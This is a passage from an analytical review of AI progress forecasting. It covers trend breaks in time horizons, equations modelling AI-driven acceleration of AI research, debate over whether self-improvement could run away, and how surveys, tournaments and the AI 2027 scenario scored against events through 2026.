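*Over eight months of progress in two* also calculated that if the fast pace continued, with time horizons doubling every month, then by the end of 2026 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person more than five years. In November, the best public models could complete tasks that take about one working week. The post said its scenario was unlikely and Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. That was too cautious in one respect, because METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is close to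 the lower of Anthropic's two estimates from April.

### A jump that did not come

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and expect a sudden change that never comes. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had started the year taking seriously the possibility of a very large jump, with 50% time horizons of around eight hours by August. Developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and trying to get much larger training runs to work, and he thought the two together could produce such a jump.

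GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.8 doublings, or about eight months at the pace Greenblatt estimated for 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but the jump did not happen.

The reasoning was sensible. Both inputs did grow, and the first reasoning models had just shown how much reinforcement learning could add. OpenAI's loss data suggest that the forecast was wrong partly because the company's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, barely improved in 2025. Knowing that a company is trying a method is much weaker evidence than knowing that the method works. Developers try many methods, outsiders hear about some of them, and a forecaster who adds a jump for each promising one will usually predict progress too early.

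### Allowing for methods nobody has seen yet

One way to allow for unknown methods is to count past breaks. Epoch AI's index goes back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, less than five years. An analyst who accepts only the 2024 break at the frontier has one event. Adding Anthropic's in late 2025 and the break in OpenAI's loss gives three. If breaks arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more is:

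| Breaks counted since March 2022 | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 35% |
| Three | 47% | 72% |

These probabilities are too uncertain to use without judgement, since the count depends on which measures and companies the analyst includes. All three events were accelerations. Slowdowns can also happen, as the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss shows, but the record is too short to estimate how often they affect capabilities.

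The other way is to widen the interval around a trend by the size of past errors. Someone who extrapolated GPT-5's horizon from August 2025 at METR's original doubling time of seven months would have expected about 10 hours by November 2026. The actual figure was about 40 hours, two doublings more. Greenblatt's scenario was wrong by nearly as much in the other direction. A range of two doublings either way would have covered both cases. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that is about seven months either way for a forecast of similar length. But two cases are very few, and errors should grow for more distant dates.

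A forecaster who widens a range of dates to allow for changes of pace should add more time on the late side than on the early side, unless there is good reason to think that speed-ups are more likely than slowdowns. Suppose a threshold is 24 months away at the present pace, and the pace changes after six months. If it doubles, the remaining 18 months shrink to nine and the threshold arrives nine months early. If it halves, the 18 months become 36 and the threshold arrives 18 months late.

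Simulation works better when combined with testing on past data. A forecaster can simulate many futures in which the trend breaks at random times and by different amounts, then check whether the same procedure, applied to data from 2023 or 2025, would have given ranges that contained what happened next. The forecaster doesn't have to guess what the next method will be, but must assume that future breaks will be similar in size to past ones. That assumption could fail badly if AI starts to discover new methods much faster than people do.

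Watching several measures could give earlier warning. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early signal and combining it with index scores after full training and evidence of how much AI speeds up research. If scores rise while loss stays flat, as happened in 2024, the later stages of training have probably changed. If loss falls while scores stay on trend, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, better results may follow once later training catches up, or the old relation between loss and scores may no longer hold.

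Loss could become a less reliable measure of progress if developers agree to limits on it, as Pachocki wants. Kaplan points out that a company could make its measured loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends a training run, because customers do not pay for low loss. Companies would also have more reason to focus on reinforcement learning, whose gains do not show up in loss.

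## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

If AI starts to find new methods faster than people do, past changes in the pace of progress will be a poor guide to future ones, and forecasters will need a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Several researchers have written such models as equations. In these models, AI does research that improves AI software (everything except the chips, including design, training methods, data and tools), and the better software does more research. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress speeds up or fades depending on which effect is stronger.

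### The feedback equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with an imaginary AI that does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. The chips can then run four researchers, which need four and a half months if the following doubling takes 18 papers. Progress slows in this example because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

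If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

The general version needs one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. With S for the level of software and R for cumulative effort,

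S = R^r

Eth and Davidson measure S so that twice the software provides twice as much AI labour on the same chips. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The workforce is twice as large, so

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the last, so growth is exponential at a steady rate. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the model produces infinitely many doublings within about 9.2 times the length of the first. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so growth slows.

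In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r differently, as the exponent in a formula for the rate of improvement, k × A^r, where A is the AI's capability. If r is 1.2, each doubling of capability takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so all the doublings together take 7.7 times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The two definitions agree only at r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. From here on, r has Eth and Davidson's meaning.

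### What a small error does to a date

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time to 1,000 times the software | Time to a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 months | 164 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

If r is estimated at 1 but the estimate is off by 0.2, the time needed could be eight months or nearly 14 years, depending on the direction of the error. Early progress would look similar in both cases. The first three doublings take 2.7 months if r is 1.2 and 3.6 months if it is 0.8, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. A forecaster who thinks the two values equally likely would expect a thousandfold improvement after about 15 months on average, which is wrong for both values.

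A fixed set of chips can do only so much, so software cannot improve forever and r must eventually fall to zero. The equation will therefore stop applying before the date at which it gives an infinite value. But the limit may be far above human level, and r could stay above 1 for many doublings.

Software can also improve quickly while progress is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is perhaps similar to the present yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If a government froze the supply of chips at the start of this period to stop AI progress, software would still improve rapidly for most of a year.

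### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from work that people have done. If software in some field doubled six times while cumulative research doubled four times, r was 1.5. Eth and Davidson collect estimates that Epoch AI made for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
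| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for a standard problem in logic | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to today's AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. At the bottom of that range progress fades, while at the top infinitely many doublings would together take only three times as long as the first. The true uncertainty is wider, because Epoch AI measured effort by counting researchers, whose average productivity may have changed.

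These figures also leave out gains from later fine-tuning and better tools, as well as entirely new abilities, because they cover only the efficiency of training. Eth and Davidson think each omission could account for up to a factor of two, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years in which researchers had more compute every year. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long. Both corrections are judgements, and the resulting range extends well to either side of 1, the dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress.

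### Experiments that need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips may find that most of them are waiting for results. The formula that Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt use to relate progress to labour can be added to the feedback equation:

research per month = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If the number of chips is fixed and AI labour grows with S, research per month grows only as S^a, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Doublings then get faster only if r is above 1/a, rather than above 1. With Greenblatt's value of 0.55 for a, that threshold is about 1.8. At the central estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last, whereas it would take 18% less time if research grew in proportion to S.

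But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets researchers run every experiment with half the compute, the number of experiments grows along with the labour, and the dividing line goes back to 1. The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

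However, some improvements may work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme case, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon have every algorithm that could help at that scale, and capabilities would stop improving until it bought more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller models.

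The data are not yet enough to determine how well labour can replace experiment compute. One attempt to estimate this from changes in their relative prices was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

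### Tasks that stay human

Eth and Davidson start their model at the moment when AI can do every part of AI research. Before then, the remaining human work limits the speed of research. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the other half at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 80% of the work, research goes five times as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Better AI software can't raise the speed above that limit until AI takes over another task, so r above 1 would not produce a runaway loop.

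Similar limits apply within the software. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model, it can cut the total cost by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

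They cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem reported that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This looks like the end of a spurt, although the agents' results came from a single run on one problem and newer models may get further.

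### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether a loop that still includes people could keep accelerating. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This requires that

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is again r, which is estimated from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and chips, so r is set to 1. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have been found to rise by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, and the model assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

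They estimate the actual effect at 9% per point, based on a reported productivity gain that they consider very likely too high. Anthropic's staff reported that AI now makes research four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% with each point, compounded.

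At 9%, a one-point improvement in a model leads to enough extra research to improve later models by a little under 0.6 points. That improvement leads to about another 0.3, and so on until the total levels off at about 2.3 points, so AI's contribution more than doubles the original gain. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point, and the total would grow without limit.

The 15% requirement is very uncertain. The table shows what it would be under other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, still assuming that research inputs tripled each year. Genewein and colleagues cite the rate of 6, and the other rates come from a survey by Cunningham and colleagues.

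| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the estimates in the bottom two rows, an effect of 9% would be about enough or more than enough. But inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

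An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added nearly 19%, enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

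Revenue can also strengthen the loop, because better models earn more money, which companies spend on chips and data. This could push the total above 1 when software alone falls short, but it works more slowly because chips take time to build.

### How long each loop takes

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each new idea immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

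If every loop takes three months, capability cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of loops fit before then. It can still grow enormously. An AI that improved by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256 in four successive loops would be 32,768 times as capable after a year.

Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the loops get shorter fast enough for their total time to be finite. If the first loop takes two years and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, the total is four years. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the loop times also approach zero. When the total is finite, adding the same small amount of capability in each loop is enough to produce infinite growth, provided that the process never stops.

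Eth and Davidson had already considered training time as an obstacle and thought it would more likely delay an explosion than prevent one. A 30-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, could make it possible to train, in a third of the time, a model that needs ten times as much effective compute. Ord accepts that loops can become much shorter but considers it very unlikely that they can approach zero. The fastest loops, such as changing the software around a model, can take seconds but cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Developing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades.

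A minimum loop time mostly affects later progress. Suppose r is 1.2, the first doubling takes two months, each loop brings one doubling and no loop can take less than half a month. Without the limit, software would become infinitely good after about 18 months. With it, the loops reach their minimum length after 12 doublings, at about 14 months, and software then doubles every half month. By month 18 it would be about a million times as good as at the start. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite improvement in a finite time, but in this example the limit doesn't slow progress in the first year.

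Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for infinity, because this depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. Even whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

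### Fast progress and a loop that amplifies itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit survives review, testing and the building of the next model. If the same improvement leaves the remaining problems 8% harder, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the effect dies out. If 90% of the benefit survives, the number is 1.125 and the effect grows with each generation.

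In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this number. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-amplifying loop. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, but this finding leaves open whether the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

Conversely, the loop can pass the critical point long before anyone could see it in the data. For example, with a reproduction number of 1.125 and six months per generation, an initial advantage takes almost three years to double, however much research the company does in each cycle.

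Measuring one company may also miss a self-sustaining loop. If each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself and gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former staff, the combined number is 1.1. The two companies together would then have a self-sustaining loop that neither company's internal records would show.

### Arguments for and against a runaway loop

Good's intelligence explosion follows from the feedback equation only if r is above the dividing line. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely" if people do not prevent it, and that growth in the number of chips would make one even more likely. Their conclusion fairly reflects their range of 0.5 to 2 for r, provided that better software makes experiments need less compute. If it doesn't, and a is 0.55, an explosion requires r to be above 1.8, and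 most of their range is below that.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that there is too little support for the growth assumptions needed for self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The estimates vary too widely to justify confidence in that growth or confidence that the self-improvement loop will fade.

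Ramez Naam, the most quantitative of the sceptics, uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures of 9% and 15% imply a much smaller factor, about 1.7. If the other inputs stay the same, Naam's factor would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points, rather than four times. That range was close to Greenblatt's guess for the spring of 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's later findings.

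Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment in November weakened this argument but did not refute his main one. Even if Cotra is right that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, the average effect since early 2025 would only just reach 15% per point if the models had gained 16 points. They had gained more than that by October, so the average would be below 15%. This supports Naam's view that the loop does not sustain itself, though probably not his estimate of how far short it falls. The latest models could still have a stronger effect than the average.

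Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and that coding assistants have made very hard technical problems approachable. He expected at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. In Burtsev's terms, a loop is lossy when little of each gain carries over to the next model. Progress can be rapid even when the reproduction number is below 1, so the progress of 2026 is not evidence against Lambert's view. His view would be hard to defend if companies learned to pass AI's improvements to the next model with little human review.

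Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. Cunningham and colleagues model a case that fits this view, in which AI rapidly becomes better at tasks with checkable answers, including the improvement of algorithms, while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve slowly. AI's self-improvement could then accelerate rapidly inside AI companies without equally fast change outside them. Progress could also spread to the broader abilities, for example if AI found a method that let models learn new tasks from very few examples.

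### Whether there is one threshold to date

Some people doubt that there will be a single moment to forecast. They expect AI to become good at different parts of AI research at different times, as it does in other work. People and AI would then do the research together for years while the pace rises, so forecasters could track the speed-up instead of waiting for a critical point. Genewein and colleagues similarly think that a series of transformative changes may describe the future better than one step at human-level AI.

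Burtsev's model has a critical point, but nothing changes abruptly when the reproduction number passes 1. The point can also be crossed more than once, because problems get harder as a method approaches its limits and a new method can make them easier again. A forecast of the date when AI research becomes self-sustaining would therefore be very hard to check, even afterwards.

Gradual automation can nevertheless speed up research suddenly. Suppose AI starts by doing half of the research and takes over another ten percentage points every six months. While people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 2 times as fast as without AI, then 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times. The last step doubles the speed, and six months later no human work remains to limit the pace. The automated share rises steadily throughout, so someone who tracked only that share would not see the acceleration.

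For this reason, a forecaster who rejects a single threshold still has to estimate the same quantities. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that regulators require developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If those times stopped falling while AI took over more of the work, progress could remain very fast, but it could not grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless they started falling again.

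## What experts forecast and how the forecasts scored

Mathematical models need values for quantities that nobody has measured well, so modellers estimate many of them by judgement. Other researchers ask people directly when AI will reach a threshold, or how likely it is to do so by a certain date. They have surveyed AI scientists, run tournaments for people with good forecasting records, and interviewed staff at AI companies. A few forecasters also publish their own probabilities and revise them through the year. By late 2026, enough of these forecasts had come due to compare them with events, and most had predicted too little progress.

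### Surveys of AI researchers

The older surveys asked researchers what would happen once AI reached human level. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after reaching that level. The median chance given for explosive technological improvement by then was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

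*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the 2016 answers with later ones. Between 2016 and 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people within 30 years of reaching human level rose from 50% to 60%. The two-year figures stayed at 10% and 20%, and none of these medians changed in the next round. Language models improved greatly in this period, but respondents were asked to assume that AI had already reached human level, so evidence that it is getting closer need not change their answers.

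The wording of the questions mattered more. Since 2016, a majority of respondents have given about a 50% chance or higher that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of human-level AI. The same surveys also produced a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years, which sounds far less dramatic.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. An older survey, available online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked how likely it was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within 30 years. The median answer was 50% in a group of leading AI authors and 90% in a group that worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

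### Panels and tournaments

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting many kinds of events. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran for four years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

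The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but it still exceeded the median expert forecast for 2026, which was equivalent to about two problems.

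In spring 2026, AI nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast within three weeks. The survey opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Their two medians imply that the horizon would double in about seven months in 2026 but then take nearly two and a half years or more to double again. Some may have expected a sharp slowdown, or worried that METR would run out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon. Others may not have compared their answers. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon sooner, with a median of 2028, so they do not always expect slower progress than experts.

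Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also gives the panel's views on AGI. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

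In November the AI Futures Project gave at least a 35% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecast differs from the panel's partly because the panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project assumed no deliberate slowdown. Even after allowing for both, the two forecasts differ greatly.

### Who came closest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of the forecasts.

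| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company (the AI 2027 scenario) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
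| 80% time horizon of three hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the worst, with a median that was wrong by 28 years. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences made it in a December 2024 survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

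He gives two reasons for his other misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so models can score very low on a test shortly before they master it.

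Not every forecast was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

Forecasts for 2025 were better than Todd's list might suggest. Epoch AI examined a survey in which the median respondent expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of the year, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the best score was 81%. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these respondents had expected for the end of 2025.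 He knew the field well, so informed people could disagree widely even about the next year or so.

Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, readers should have expected it to take six to 18. A one-year delay hardly matters for a benchmark score, but a threefold error would turn a two-year forecast of full automation into six years. Todd also selected the forecasts himself and did not calculate a common score for each group, so his ranking of the groups is only a rough guide.

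### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains dated figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities, which makes it unusually easy to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compared how fast each quantity had changed with the pace in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is a third of the predicted pace.

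In February 2026 they concluded that quantitative progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, with a best score of 74.5% against a prediction of 85% by mid-2025. As more data arrived, they raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90% in August.

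The grade depends on how the authors combine the measures. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. An event 24 months into the scenario would take 41 months at 58% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%, so this choice could move the forecast date of a threshold by a year. The result for time horizons similarly depends on the forecast used for comparison. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error.

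Uplift is even harder to grade. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that nobody can observe it directly and that the team had since revised its estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025. The low grade for uplift therefore mostly reflected the revised starting point rather than slower growth.

Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than has occurred. AI 2027 described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later than the dates in the scenario. Its grade measures how closely events followed that scenario, not whether the authors gave the right probabilities to faster and slower futures.

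### One forecaster's dates through 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He has published enough forecast dates to show how he responds to evidence. At the start of 2026, his median date for an Automated Coder was later than the scenario's, but he then moved it earlier twice.

| Forecast | Median for an Automated Coder | Time left |
|---|---|---|
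| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | A little over 2 years |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 15 months |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had enlarged its task suite, and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by more than six months. Part of the revision therefore came from his new estimate of the threshold, which no benchmark had measured.

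Eli Lifland used much of the same evidence and moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November the group switched to a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo's median for it had been 2029, but he and his co-authors now all expected it in 2027.

A good forecaster may change a date by a lot as evidence comes in, but should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next month already has reason to choose it now. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in a row towards earlier dates would happen one time in eight. The group's three such revisions are therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly since it had moved its dates later in 2025.

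There is also a limit to how much a calibrated forecaster's probability should move on average. Suppose a question starts with probability p and eventually resolves as yes or no. If no revision is predictable from earlier ones, the expected sum of all the squared changes is

p × (1 − p)

Starting from 30%, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast should average 0.21. Moving from 30% to 60% and then to 75% gives a sum of only 0.11, so even these large steps are compatible with good updating. Moving from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and then to 70% again gives 0.48, which would suggest that the forecaster was overreacting to each piece of news. Kokotajlo's published medians during 2026 look more like the steady path, although a single path is not enough to show whether the updating was good.

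His August model is a stronger sign of overconfidence. It gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report in November. One such surprise could be bad luck, and the true speed-up may have been smaller. But Lifland and colleagues attribute the miss to their model, which probably allowed too narrow a range for how soon AI could begin to speed up research.

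Mowshowitz makes the opposite criticism, that many of the November revisions corrected a failure to update earlier. He thinks forecasters should have paid more attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already disclosing about their internal pace. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleagues noted that researchers they respected at the companies expected automated research sooner than they themselves did, but gave this little weight. Some caution was sensible, because companies have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, but given how company leaders did in Todd's comparison, Kokotajlo and his colleagues probably discounted the researchers' views too much.

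### Forecasts of acceleration itself

Few surveys have asked directly whether AI research will speed up. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight people who forecast AI and ten superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would have to be three times as fast for those two years, so if effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years.

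The AI forecasters gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the AI forecasters' only to 20.5%, so the two groups largely agreed about what such AI would mean. They agreed much less when told to suppose that a panel of experts thought AI could replace human researchers. The AI forecasters then considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained very sceptical.

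The groups disagreed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The AI forecasters' median estimates were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a tenfold acceleration.

The pilot had only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have shifted the medians considerably. Some also interpreted the terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless uses the pilot to illustrate expert disagreement about acceleration, which shows that little better evidence was available.

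Interviews give less exact numbers but more of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more of AI research. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

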